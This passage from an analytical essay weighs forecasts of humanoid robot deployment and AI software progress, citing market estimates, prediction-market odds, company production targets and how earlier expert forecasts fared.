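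The $251 billion estimate in Robozaps' *2026* requires growth to accelerate from about 43% a year between 2025 ($3.14 billion) and 2029 ($13.25 billion) to about 63% a year over the following six years. The 2025 figure also looks high. Divided among 16,000 robots, it comes to nearly $200,000 each, about ten times the price of NEO. It may include software, services and parts, in which case it is a poor guide to the number of robots at work.

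Forecasters without an obvious commercial interest can be just as optimistic. In October 2025, the estimate from 23 forecasters in Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) was that 3.47 million would be sold for domestic tasks before 2031. Even if every humanoid went to a household, annual production would have to grow about 2.7-fold every year from 2025 to reach that total. Such estimates can also be careless. In mid-2025, Manifold's *Will 100K humanoid robots be manufactured before 2028?* put the chance of making 10,000 humanoids before 2028 at 91% and the chance of making 5,000 at only 88%. These odds are inconsistent, because making 10,000 includes making 5,000.

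Company targets have been far too high. Agility built a factory with a stated target of 10,000 humanoids a year, but Denain and Rivière estimate that it makes 150 to 500. In November, Waymo was also far short of its fleet target for the end of 2026. Brooks cites the head of a humanoid company who expects robots in 10% of US households by 2030. That would take roughly 13 million robots in the US alone, while Denain and Rivière's plausible range for the whole world is 5 to 10 million a year after a huge rise in demand.

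Some executives have become more cautious. Brooks quotes Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, as saying in a December 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article that the company was still trying to work out how to make a humanoid that does useful work.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of single measures of software progress have often been too low. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked survey participants to predict the longest time horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* likewise finds that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert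 is substantially underestimating progress.

One exception, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, was a benchmark on which models fell short of the forecast, although between them they had solved 87% of its problems. The article suggests that the shortfall may have been due to chance.

Software milestones with several conditions have taken longer than forecasters expected. The median forecast for the weakly general AI question was October 2026 when that date was less than two years away, but by July 2026 the median was another two years away. A system must meet every condition, so failing one can delay the date even while most scores improve rapidly. The forecast about ensembles also requires all five of its claims to come true.

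Companies have mostly promised too much from robots too soon, while Brooks's pessimism has proved accurate about household robots but not about taxis. Older expert forecasts are often too vague to score. In 2016, a panel of academics and industry figures considered life in a typical North American city in 2030, and Robohub's *What artificial intelligence will look like in 2030* (2016) says that AI would "continue to make inroads in nearly every area of our lives", a description that almost any amount of progress would fit.

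Correcting for these errors suggests that software skills will arrive somewhat sooner than the expert median by 2030, and that robot deployments will fall well below company targets. The correction is less certain for motor skill, because forecasts that put dates on what robots can do are recent and few have reached their deadlines. The furniture and computer questions will provide a clearer test, but probably not until close to the deadline.
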